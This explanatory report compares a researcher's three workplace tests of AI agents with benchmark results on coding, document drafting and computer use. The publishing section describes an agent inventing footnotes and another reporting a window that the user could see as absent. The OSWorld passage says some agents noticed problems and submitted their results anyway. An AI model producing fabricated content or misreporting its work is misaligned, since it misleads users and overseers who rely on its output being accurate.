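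Hardly any user of gotree would reject it for that. Requiring a 100% pass rate is therefore stricter than the acceptance standard Ho applied to his own tasks, but requiring only 90% would be far too lenient, because nobody could rely on an interpreter that runs one program in ten incorrectly. How serious the failures are matters more than how many there are. The GATE replica had a working interface, but Ho found it unusable, mainly because many of its predictions were wrong.

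MirrorCode also shows how long an agent can keep working when given an exact specification of what to produce. One run on a large program lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600, whereas many programming benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task. Adamczewski, the benchmark's lead developer, explained on Epoch AI's podcast that a sufficiently precise specification lets the agent keep track of its progress. It can then work through many times more text than fits in its context window, the amount a model can take in at once, by repeatedly condensing its earlier work.

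Claude Code had much less of this help with GATE. It could look at the live page, but it had no ready-made tests for finding wrong figures, and Ho spent at most an hour on the task. This probably explains part of the difference between the two results. The models in MirrorCode were also newer, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the tests.

The MirrorCode scores could be inflated because the target programs are mostly open source, so models may have seen the original code during training. Epoch screened for memorisation and found that AI rebuilt several programs without any sign of it and failed to rebuild some that it showed signs of having memorised. Memorisation may have helped, but it is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results.

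The launch scores also cannot serve as a baseline for Epoch's current leaderboard. The leaderboard leaves out the small programs and uses 15 medium and large ones, each in two programming languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. Each model gets three attempts per task, each limited to 10 billion tokens and seven days. At launch, most attempts had a limit of 1 billion tokens and none had a time limit. Epoch still describes the benchmark as not fully solved.

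A model's general ranking is an imperfect guide to how well it will build software. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's combined index but lower on its software engineering index (164 to 167).

### Passing tests and being merged

MirrorCode checks what a program does, but colleagues also have to read, correct and add to the code. Open-source projects offer a way to study this. A contributor submits a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, and a project maintainer decides whether to merge it.

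METR first studied this on a small scale in *Research Update* (2025), which tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real programming tasks. The model passed the maintainers' own tests on 38% of them (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed some of its pull requests by hand and judged that none of those could be merged as they were.

A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, followed in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from twelve open-source projects, in which automated tests check whether a fix is correct. Four active maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests on 95 issues. The pull requests came from five models, the oldest of which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers were not told whether a person or an AI had written each one, although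 some may have guessed.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. They rated the average human fix as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so maintainers evidently disagree about details. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its fixes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below those from the automated tests. About half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. The adjusted difference ranged from 18 points for the machine-learning library scikit-learn to 43 for the testing tool pytest.

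Some of the rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not solve the original problem, even though they had passed the tests. METR also tried a more lenient criterion, counting every fix that the maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The scores were still roughly half the test scores, so the maintainers' fussiness over the last details does not explain the result.

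The choice of standard also greatly affects time horizons. METR estimated a 50% horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the automated tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant approval by the maintainers. Both figures are rough, because the benchmark has few tasks that take people very long.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises. METR thinks that better prompts and more elicitation could solve many of the problems with style and conventions. Two unusual review conditions also affected acceptance, one making it harder for the agents and the other easier: the maintainers could not run the project's automatic checks, but METR told them to overlook missing tests. For an employer, the finding means that somebody has to review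 and often correct code that has already passed its tests, and the cost of using the agent should include that person's time.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so those tests can fail a different solution that is just as good. METR looked for such cases among 31 fixes that had failed the tests and found them on only one of 27 issues. The sample is small, but it suggests that wrongly rejected fixes account for little of the difference.

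The models in METR's study are now old. The closest newer evidence comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark for which more than twenty maintainers created tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers also wrote the criteria for a mergeable solution, which cover correctness, test quality, style and whether the change stays within scope. The benchmark's second revision has 150 tasks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

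Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) introduced a harder set of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, and the next-best model, Grok 4.7, 28.6%. A solution gets zero if it fails any criterion that would block a merge, and otherwise receives a weighted score for the criteria it meets, so these percentages are not the share of solutions that a maintainer would merge. Unlike in METR's study, maintainers do not review each solution themselves.

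The reference solutions in the new set change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, and the codebases are larger. The two leading models scored 9 and 11 points lower than on version 1.1, while the four others that Cognition lists scored 19 to 26 points lower. Tasks that require larger changes may therefore separate models that looked similar on smaller ones. But Cognition also made the grading stricter, so task size may be only part of the reason.

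Being merged is an imperfect standard, because merged code may still need fixing. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 agent-written pull requests after they were merged and compared them with human ones in the same projects. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work. For example, if 10% of human merges needed a fix, about 15% of agent merges would. The agents may have worked on different kinds of problems, so code quality may not explain the whole difference. In 70% of cases, the agent that wrote the original change also made the fix. Little about a pull request at the time of the merge indicated whether it would need a fix.

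Some faults are never fixed because nobody notices them. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured the effects of 30 merged changes in which agents had tried to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement on the main workload, while nine brought no significant gain or made it slower. Many of the tests submitted with the changes could not have caught this, because in 17 of 28 cases they also passed on the old code. As with the GATE replica, someone had to run both versions and compare the results.

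### The parts of the job that a replica leaves out

Ho noted that copying the GATE interface differed from the original job done by Epoch's web developers. Claude Code had a finished paper and a finished page to refer to, which made the task easier. But it couldn't discuss the work with the people who had designed the economic model, as the developers could many times, and this made the task harder.

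Those discussions determine much of what a new tool should do. An economist who tries an early version may find that a parameter needs a narrower range, or that two graphs are confusing side by side. When Epoch built the original tool, somebody had to realise that users would want to compare scenarios. In the replica task, the agent only had to copy the comparison mode from the existing page, so even a perfect copy doesn't show that the agent would have thought of the feature.

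MirrorCode deliberately leaves out the work of figuring out what a colleague needs from a short request, so it provides little evidence about whether an agent can do that. Its documentation, example inputs and working original program fully specify what the new program should do, which is why the results are so easy to check. The benchmark is good evidence that an agent can carry out a very large programming job once someone has specified it completely.

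Issues in open-source projects are closer to ordinary work, but they too lose context when they become test questions. OpenAI observes that they often grew out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the written issue and the tests do not always match. An agent that sees only the issue may have to guess what the others agreed on. Cognition's experience with Devin suggests that models are weak at this, since it found that they struggle to infer what users want, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term effects of a change.

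A tester could bring some of this back into the GATE task. The agent would get the paper and a short description of the intended users, but not the finished page. A person who knows the model would answer the agent's questions from a prepared sheet, so that every agent gets the same answers. After the first version, the agent would receive a fixed set of change requests, ideally ones the real developers had to deal with. The tester would record which questions the agent asked, whether it met the new requests and whether it broke anything that already worked. A person would then have to judge the page's design, but the tester could still check the numbers against the official model.

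## Analysing data and drafting documents

### The newsletter article

Ho's second task was an article for Epoch's newsletter about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025, using forecasts from a survey by AI Digest. Ho had already published his own article about it, so the model he chose, Claude Opus 4.5, did not have to come up with a subject.

Claude's first draft had no graphs and no links to relevant sources. It left out some of the survey questions, although Ho had supplied all of them, and it described the participants only near the end. The writing was a little stiff.

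The draft also explained results without evidence. Forecasters had greatly underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Claude suggested that cybersecurity tests had received less public attention than coding or mathematics tests, so forecasters may have known less about how fast models were improving. Epoch AI's Ho could find no justification for this. The suggestion might be true, but a list of forecasts and outcomes shows only the size and direction of the errors. Explaining them would require other evidence, such as the forecasters' own reasoning.

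In response to about forty comments from Ho, each a sentence or two long, Claude fixed some of the problems and added graphs and links. But it also introduced new faults, and it sometimes failed to fix details that normally take several rounds, such as putting text in the right part of a graph. After the second round, the article was readable but still stilted, with many inaccuracies and some terms that Ho thought needed better explanation. He thought he would be better off starting again.

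Rejecting a draft can be sensible even when every fault in it is small. An editor can fix a known fault quickly, but after finding several, he has reason to distrust the rest of the article. Checking someone else's account of a data set can take as long as writing a new one.

### Data, graphs, context and prose

Ho thought Claude's data analysis, graphs and limited knowledge of his preferences were bigger obstacles than its prose. Fixing one of these may not improve the others.

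The data analysis left out survey questions and included explanations that the data didn't support. A short script could catch the omissions by comparing the draft with the list of questions. Unsupported explanations are harder to catch, because someone has to judge what the data can show.

Models were already much better at analysis when they had a known result to aim for. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, written shortly after GDPval came out, describes a professor giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 an economics paper and its data and asking it to reproduce the findings. Claude sorted through the files, translated the statistical code from Stata into Python and reported that it had reproduced the results. The professor checked some of them by hand and had GPT-5 Pro repeat the work, and everything matched. Claude could compare its numbers with the published ones in this task, whereas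 Ho's files didn't show which findings were interesting or why the forecasters had been wrong.

More recent models still have trouble with demanding analysis. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scores 40.9% on the company's internal data science tasks, compared with 30.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not describe the tasks there, so it is hard to know how closely they resemble Ho's.

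A low score can also reflect a strict scoring rule. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes AA-AnalystAgent, which has 80 questions about spreadsheets and documents. An agent gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly in all five attempts, so an agent with a 90% chance of being right on each attempt would score about 59% (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Artificial Analysis uses this rule because an analyst's answers are only useful if nobody has to recheck them.

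To check a graph, the agent has to produce the image and look at it, because it is not obvious from the code that a label will cover a line.

Ho did not expect context to remain a problem for long, because he thought it should be fairly easy to tell an AI about his preferences and Epoch's worldview. This may be harder than he expected, since writers often notice a preference only when a draft goes against it. But Ho's comments record some of his preferences, so a tester could include them in the prompt for the next article and see whether the same faults return.

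He was more pessimistic about the writing itself, partly because AI companies have less to gain from it. The US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, and roughly 350,000 writing jobs with median pay of around $70,000. Multiplying jobs by median pay gives about $226 billion for software and $25 billion for writing, a ninefold difference. Developers also have no clear score to improve, because it is hard to say what makes one paragraph better than another.

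### How professionals wrote the GDPval tasks

GDPval tests document drafting on a much larger scale. It has 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five for each occupation. The researchers included an occupation only if at least 60% of its work, weighted by O*NET ratings, did not require physical activity.

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists the occupations GDPval covers, which range from lawyers, accountants and nurses to concierges and private detectives. They include journalists and editors, whose work is close to Ho's, but those two occupations account for only ten of the public tasks.

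The professionals who wrote the tasks needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and the researchers accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable that the professional produced. The median task in the full set takes a professional four hours, and the longest takes 605 hours.

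Every task had at least three human reviews, and five on average. A generalist first checked that it met the project's requirements. Someone from the occupation then judged whether it was representative and whether a colleague could complete it with the context provided. A third reviewer sent comments until the task was good enough. OpenAI's models also screened the tasks for problems, such as work that looked too simple, but the experts decided whether to act on the suggestions.

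Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one of the public tasks, which is for an audio technician on tour with a band. The agent has to draw a one-page plan of the stage. The request explains what each of the five musicians plays and needs to hear. It also specifies the page layout, the position of the front of the stage, the label for each microphone and the direction in which to number the speakers. A technician therefore doesn't have to find out what the band wants, though a skilled one may draw a clearer plan than a beginner.

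Experts rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified, meaning the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would be in practice. They considered only 8% underspecified.

### Blind comparison

In a *blind comparison*, an expert picks the better of two outputs without knowing which came from the AI. GDPval's graders work in the task's occupation. They read the request and the reference files, rank two or more unlabelled deliverables and explain their choice. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. For the main results, every model attempted each of the 220 public tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

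The blinding was imperfect. *GDPval* explains that the researchers removed the models' names from the files but left the style and content alone. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. A grader who recognised a model's work could have marked it up or down for that reason.

A model's deliverable can win, tie or lose against the professional's, and the headline score is the share of wins and ties. It is tempting to read 50% on this measure as parity, but parity is slightly higher. Suppose two equally good professionals tie in a share *t* of comparisons. Each of them wins half of the rest, so each wins or ties in

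(1 − *t*)/2 + *t* = (1 + *t*)/2

of all comparisons. With 10% ties, parity is at 55%. A model that scored 50% would win 40% of the time and lose 50%.

Graders often disagreed with each other. To measure this, the researchers gave each verdict a value *x* of 1 if the model won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it lost. The agreement between two graders is the average of

1 − |*x*₁ − *x*₂|,

and it came to 71%. Two graders who picked winners by tossing a coin would reach 50%. Some disagreement is natural when two pieces of work are about equally good, and graders did agree more about weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. Over almost two thousand comparisons, much of the disagreement averages out. A single verdict is far less certain, and Ho's rejection of the article was a single verdict.

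OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which is much cheaper than a human expert. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less often than a second expert did. But it was less reliable on the output of capable OpenAI models, perhaps because it is based on GPT-5 and models often favour their own responses. It also cannot reliably grade 12 of the public tasks, such as those that require internet access. The researchers therefore still recommend human experts.

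### Why models lost

Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model at the launch in September 2025, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. It did particularly well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was more accurate. Models did best on tasks that take people less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

The researchers grouped the graders' explanations to find out why models lost. Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they did not fully follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently promised files but did not deliver them. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated, but this was not the most common reason for losing.

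Work that lost the comparison could still be usable. Other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables and considered about 29% unfit for use, including 3% that would have been catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer. In 23% of cases, they disagreed with the original verdict and preferred the model's version. The remaining half or so were acceptable but worse than the professional's.

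### Effort, prompts and context

The researchers also varied the test conditions and found that both o3 and GPT-5 scored higher when they spent more effort on reasoning.

A better prompt also improved GPT-5's results. It told the model to convert its documents into images, check every page for cut-off or overlapping text, and fix any problems it found. The share of cases in which agents inspected their work visually rose from 15% to 97%. The prompt eliminated the black squares that had spoiled more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, and the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The win rate rose by five percentage points.

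Many of the formatting errors therefore occurred because the agents never looked at their output. Ho's misplaced graph labels may have had the same cause. But looking did not fix most of the presentations, and GPT-5 still lost many comparisons for other reasons.

In another experiment, the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing context about where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts and had particular trouble working out the missing context. This experiment used an earlier version of the public tasks, so its win rates are not comparable with the main results.

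### Scores since the launch

Models improved quickly on GDPval. Aman Arora's December 2025 review of *GDPval* gave GPT-5.2 a score of 70.9%. Four months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported wins or ties in 84.9% of comparisons for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

At that level, comparing a model's work with one professional's reveals little about further progress, because the model already wins or ties most of the time. *GDPval* anticipated this and suggested replacing the human deliverables with those of stronger models. Comparisons between models have since become the usual way to report results. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed scores from GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of the benchmark, instead of win rates against professionals. The launch results for GPT-6 Astra include neither measure.

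GDPval-AA uses the 220 public tasks. Agents can run commands and browse the web for up to 250 turns, but they cannot ask the user questions. An AI judge then compares two models' deliverables without being told which models produced them. Artificial Analysis draws the judge for each comparison from a panel of three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5) to reduce the influence of any one model's preference for its own family.

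The results become Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a model whose rating is *d* points higher than its opponent's has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a tie counts as half a win. Artificial Analysis sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 points. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, which corresponds to an expected score of about 82% against the DeepSeek model. Meta's Muse Wonder Full had 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1856. The margins of error are around 25 points each way, so Artificial Analysis' ranking does not establish which of the three is best. Claude Fable 5.2, which does better than Opus 5.5 on many other tests, had 1830.

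These ratings show which models AI judges prefer, but not how the work compares with a professional's. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the previous version used professionals' work to anchor the scale. The current version compares models only with each other. All the models could improve at the same rate without changing the differences between their ratings, and an Elo rating of 1866 does not mean that an employer would accept the work.

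Artificial Analysis no longer includes GDPval-AA in its main index. The index's largest test of office work is now AA-Briefcase, which has 91 tasks from four business projects, each lasting several simulated weeks and containing thousands of files. The agent has to work out for itself what matters in these files, which include chat exports, emails, interview transcripts and board papers. For later tasks, every model may receive the same standard versions of earlier work, so that one early mistake doesn't spoil the rest of the project. AA-Briefcase is broader than GDPval, but the agent still gets no feedback while it works.

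### Why a model could match experts and still fail Ho's test

By the time Ho rejected Claude's article, GPT-5.2 had matched professionals on GDPval. The two results are compatible, because GPT-5.2 still lost almost 30% of its comparisons and Ho had tested a different model on only one article. He may have picked a task that models were bad at. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because newer models have since failed to meet Epoch's standard on a larger set of its tasks.

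Context probably explains part of the difference. GDPval's reviewers made sure that a professional from outside the company could do each task with what was in the prompt. Ho gave Claude data and examples, but Claude had to infer from the examples what Epoch considers a good article. The experiment with shorter prompts partly supports this explanation. GPT-5 did worse when it had to work out more for itself, but the researchers had removed practical instructions rather than knowledge of an organisation's taste. Missing context cannot explain why Claude left out questions that were in its files or made claims without evidence.

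GDPval's one-shot format, which OpenAI names as a limitation, is a less convincing explanation. Ho gave Claude two rounds of comments, which models don't get in GDPval, and this should have made his test easier. But GDPval doesn't measure how well a model revises, and in Ho's test the revisions introduced new faults.

The two tests also apply different standards. A GDPval deliverable only has to be as good as another one, and both could be unusable. This is a real possibility, since the maintainers in METR's study of code rejected even some human fixes that their projects had already merged. However, the experts who rated GPT-5's losses did use an absolute standard, and they were not very strict. GPT-5's win rate in the paper's cost analysis was 39%, so it lost at most 61% of comparisons. If 29% of those losses were unfit for use, they made up at most about 18% of all its deliverables. That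 figure leaves out any unfit deliverables among the wins, which nobody checked for. Still, it suggests that comparing models with professionals did not hide much work that the experts would have called unusable.

Unlike Ho, the experts did not have to use the work. He would have sent the article to Epoch's subscribers under his own name, and readers would have held him responsible for the claim about Cybench. A grader who notices the same claim can mark it down and still prefer the article for its clear structure. This responsibility seems a likely reason for Ho's stricter judgement, but no experiment has tested this directly. To test it, a newsletter's editors could read an AI article and a human one without knowing which is which, then say first which is better and then whether they would publish each under their own name. If they often preferred the AI article but still refused to publish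 it, their standard for publishing would explain more of the gap than the quality of the writing.

Such a test would also show whether Ho judged the article more harshly because he knew an AI had written it. METR's maintainers rejected many AI fixes without being told who had written them, so prejudice against AI is not needed to explain a high rejection rate, though it may have affected Ho's judgement.

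### When a draft saves time

For a person in Ho's position, the practical question is whether it's worth asking for an AI draft at all. *GDPval* offers a simple way to estimate this. An expert gets a deliverable from the model, reviews it, and does the whole task without AI if it is not good enough. Let *M* be the time the model takes, *R* the review time, *H* the time the expert needs to do the task alone, and *w* the probability that the deliverable is good enough. The expected time is

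*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*.

On the public tasks, *H* was 404 minutes on average and *R* was 109 minutes. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, which is 90 times as fast as the expert, but somebody also has to read the output and redo the failures. With GPT-5's win rate of 39% as *w*, the expected time is about 360 minutes, so the expert would work only 1.12 times as fast as without AI.

The AI draft saves time only if *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*, which is about 28% with these figures. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, so using it would have slowed the expert down.

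If the expert keeps asking GPT-5 for new versions until one is good enough, the estimate rises to 1.39 times the speed and 1.63 times the cost efficiency. One Useful Thing describes this as working forty percent faster and sixty percent cheaper. At those ratios, the work would take 28% less time and cost 39% less.

The estimate treats every loss as work to redo from scratch, which is too pessimistic because the experts considered about half of GPT-5's losses acceptable. It also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses, which makes it too optimistic. It uses the win rate as the chance that the expert will accept the work, but that chance can be much lower for someone as demanding as Ho. For the article, he gave a 5% chance of success by the end of 2026. If *w* were that low, asking for a draft first would take 497 minutes instead of 404 with GDPval's average times,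 even before counting the time needed to write forty comments.

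## Publishing across several applications

In Ho's third task at Epoch, the agent had to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and Substack. It didn't need to come up with ideas or weigh evidence, and Ho calls most of this two-hour job "boring grunt work".

### The steps and the failures

Epoch keeps the files of its website on GitHub. As Epoch AI's Ho describes it, the website half of the job includes these steps:

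1. Create a branch, a separate version of the files that people can edit without affecting the live site.
2. Add a document in Markdown, a plain-text format for web pages, with the right metadata.
3. Copy in the text.
4. Format the tables.
5. Attach the images.

Substack is easier but has quirks of its own:

6. Copy in the text again.
7. Take screenshots of the tables from the preview of the website and insert them as images, because Substack has no tables.
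8. Add the footnotes by hand, because they don't carry over from Google Docs.

The two halves are connected, since a mistake in a table on the website would also end up in the newsletter.

Ho first tried Claude, which worked through an extension for the Chrome browser. It clicked on the File menu to download the document and reported that no window had opened, although Ho could see one. It then tried to copy the whole text at once, didn't get all of it, and went down the page copying one block at a time. This was so slow that Ho restarted the task. On the second try, Claude had the same problem and began scrolling through the article to read it from screenshots, and Ho gave up on it.

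Ho switched to ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent. It got stuck working out which tabs were open, but after another try it copied the main text onto Substack, which impressed him after what he had just watched. When it added the footnotes, it didn't use Substack's footnote feature, left some out, and made up the rest. It also put the cursor in the wrong place, which caused odd formatting.

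The invented footnotes are the most serious of these faults because they are harder to notice than a missing table. A reader has to check them against the original to find out that they are false.

In this run, the cursor also stopped on the publish button. The article had already gone out, so publishing it again would have sent it to over ten thousand people a second time, but nothing happened and Ho was able to step in. Both attempts failed on Substack, which Ho considers the easier half of the job.

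### Why the easiest task went worst

Ho explains the result with Moravec's paradox, the observation that AI is often good at what people find hard and bad at what they find easy. The paradox describes this pattern without explaining it. Part of the cause is probably how agents see a screen.

A person copying text watches the screen continuously and notices at once if a menu opens or a selection stops halfway. Agents that operate a computer visually usually work from separate screenshots, and the screen can change between them. This may be why Claude missed the window that Ho saw, though Ho couldn't tell what had gone wrong. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks from the research group XLANG Lab, describes a clearer case. In a travel-booking task, a promotional pop-up kept moving. The agent could see the close button, but it had moved by the time the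 agent clicked.

For reasons like this, many tasks that are quick for people are hard for agents. Of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents (an average score above 0.7 out of 1), while 44% were hard (an average below 0.3). Longer tasks were hard more often, including 76% of those that take a person more than two hours.

Publishing also gives an agent little feedback. Substack doesn't compare a post with the Google Doc it came from, so no error message appears when a footnote is missing or false. The agents in MirrorCode could test their programs at any time, but an agent on Substack has to think to check its post and then read it against the Google Doc.

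METR's time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, so a headline horizon of five hours corresponded to only 3 to 7.5 minutes for this kind of work. But the visual horizons were growing at about the same rate, roughly two doublings a year. At that rate, they would take about 2 to 2.75 years to reach the two hours that publishing takes Ho. That would be some time in 2028, which is consistent with Ho's own forecast of even odds by mid-2028. However, the calculation assumes that the task is hard because it is long, and some of the difficulty may come from short steps such as closing the moving pop-up, which takes a person only a second.

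### Many steps in a row

Even an agent that rarely makes mistakes can have trouble with a long procedure. If it gets each of *n* steps right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, then the probability that it gets all of them right is

*p*^*n*.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete all thirty steps in 74% of runs. At 95% per step, it will complete them in only 21% of runs. To complete them in 90% of runs, it would need to get each step right 99.65% of the time, or make about one mistake in 285 steps.

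Thirty steps is low for this kind of work. Claude Opus 4.7, taking one action per step, averaged 318 steps per OSWorld 2.0 task. At a 99% success rate per step, the formula gives an overall success rate of about 4%, but Opus 4.7 fully completed 13.9% of the tasks. This comparison is rough because the tasks vary in length and nobody knows the true success rate per step. Still, the formula is too pessimistic if it assumes that every wrong click makes the whole task fail, since an agent that misses a button can usually click again.

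Repair is easy to add to the calculation. If the agent notices and fixes a share *d* of its mistakes, the probability of a correct result becomes

(*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*)^*n*.

If *p* is 95% and *d* is 80%, each step ends up right 99% of the time, and the success rate for thirty steps rises from 21% to 74%. An agent that catches four out of five of its mistakes therefore succeeds as often as one that makes a fifth as many mistakes and catches none.

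In mid-2026, agents put little effort into fixing their mistakes. *OSWorld 2.0* classified how several models spent their effort and found that recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of it for each model. Most runs ended with the task partly done and partly wrong, so the low share probably doesn't mean that there was little to repair. In some of these runs, the agent had noticed a problem and submitted the result anyway.

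Independence also fails when an agent repeats the same mistake. ChatGPT seems to have started its footnotes with a wrong method and kept using it. Suppose an article has thirty footnotes, and an agent has a 95% chance of using the right method for all of them and a 5% chance of using a wrong one throughout. On average, 95% of the footnotes will be right, just as if the agent had a separate 5% chance of getting each one wrong. But all thirty will be right 95% of the time instead of 21%.

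A repeated mistake is easier to spot, because checking any one footnote reveals it. But starting again is less likely to fix it, as Ho found with Claude, because an agent that misunderstands the software will probably misunderstand it on the next attempt too.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A tester who runs a task *k* times can report the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, or the probability that every attempt succeeds, *p*^*k*, which can be much lower. Here *p* is now the success rate for the whole task, and the attempts are independent. The last column of the table applies the second formula to a newsletter published weekly for a year.

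| Success rate per attempt | At least once in 4 | All 4 | All 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.8% | 41% | less than 0.01% |
| 95% | more than 99.9% | 81% | 7% |
| 99% | more than 99.9% | 96% | 59% |
| 99.9% | more than 99.9% | 99.6% | 95% |

In practice, extra attempts can help far less than the second column suggests. OpenAI reports that on SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved 96% within four, so it must have failed many of the same tasks each time. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% in one attempt to 99.2% within four.

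These figures don't show how consistent Astra is. If 88.0% is its average over the same four attempts, it could have solved anywhere from 54% to 84% of the tasks all four times. Reverse engineering is quite unlike publishing a newsletter, but a company that wants to use an agent every week also needs to know how consistently it succeeds.

Which figure matters depends on whether failures can be discarded. An editor can delete three bad drafts of an article and keep the fourth, if he can tell which one is good. But nobody can recall an email from ten thousand inboxes, so an agent with permission to send one has to get it right every time.

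### Computer use on OSWorld 2.0

Older tests of computer use consisted of short tasks. The median task in the original OSWorld benchmark takes a person about two minutes, and agents have nearly mastered its updated version, with a top score of 90.2% in August on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The median task in OSWorld 2.0 takes about 1.6 hours, close to Ho's two hours, and about three-quarters of the tasks involve at least two applications or web services.

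One of the tasks is an expense claim. The agent has to read the company's guidelines, fill in a form on an old reimbursement portal, and find the right amounts in receipts, emails and bank records. It also needs some employee details that appear only in an earlier report. During the work, a new email changes what the agent has to do, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user. A language model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

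The scoring program checks an average of about 27 points per task. An agent's partial score is the average share of these points it gets, weighted by importance, and its strict score is the share of tasks on which it gets all of them. When the benchmark launched in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with a partial score of 54.8% and a strict score of 20.6%, at about $72 per task. Among the models whose results the researchers broke down by task length, none completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

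Partial scores have risen a lot since then. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75. These tests used only the tasks that work without internet access, and the times come from a simulation. Claude Fable 5.1 leads Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* with 77.9%.

These are partial scores, which are easy to misread as the share of jobs completed. Steel.dev, which collects published results, lists a strict score of 41.7% for the same Fable 5.1 run. Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the grading, so that run isn't directly comparable with the others. Sai, an agent from the company Simular, has a partial score of 73.0%, almost the same as Astra's, and a strict score of 28.25%. Epoch AI uses the strict score in its chart. The strict score suits publishing tasks better, because an article with the right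 text but false footnotes would earn a good partial score.

The two scores also suggest that Sai's failures were concentrated in certain tasks. If an agent had a 73% chance of passing each of 27 checks, independently of the others, it would complete about one task in 5,000. Sai completed more than one in four. An average success rate per step therefore can't predict how many jobs an agent will finish.

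More recent models are better at long professional tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). On version 1.1 of the benchmark, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Qwen 4 at 46.7%. These scores are only indirect evidence of how well models click through websites, because graphical software is the main tool in just 34% of the benchmark's public tasks.

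### AutomationBench and the hidden traps of office software

An agent can avoid the screen if the applications have an API, an interface that lets programs exchange data. Zapier, a company whose software connects other companies' applications, tests this in AutomationBench. The benchmark has 47 simulated applications, including versions of Gmail, Slack and Zoom, and more than 600 private test tasks in six areas of business. The agent searches descriptions of about 500 API functions to find the ones it needs, then calls them.

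The AI gets one message and can't ask clarifying questions. Everything it needs is somewhere in the simulated company, but often not where one would first look. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) is designed to include irrelevant data, records with similar names and policies that override the obvious choice. Even the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 97% of a set of simple tasks without such obstacles, but it scored 1.5% with them. The best model at the launch in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 9.9%.

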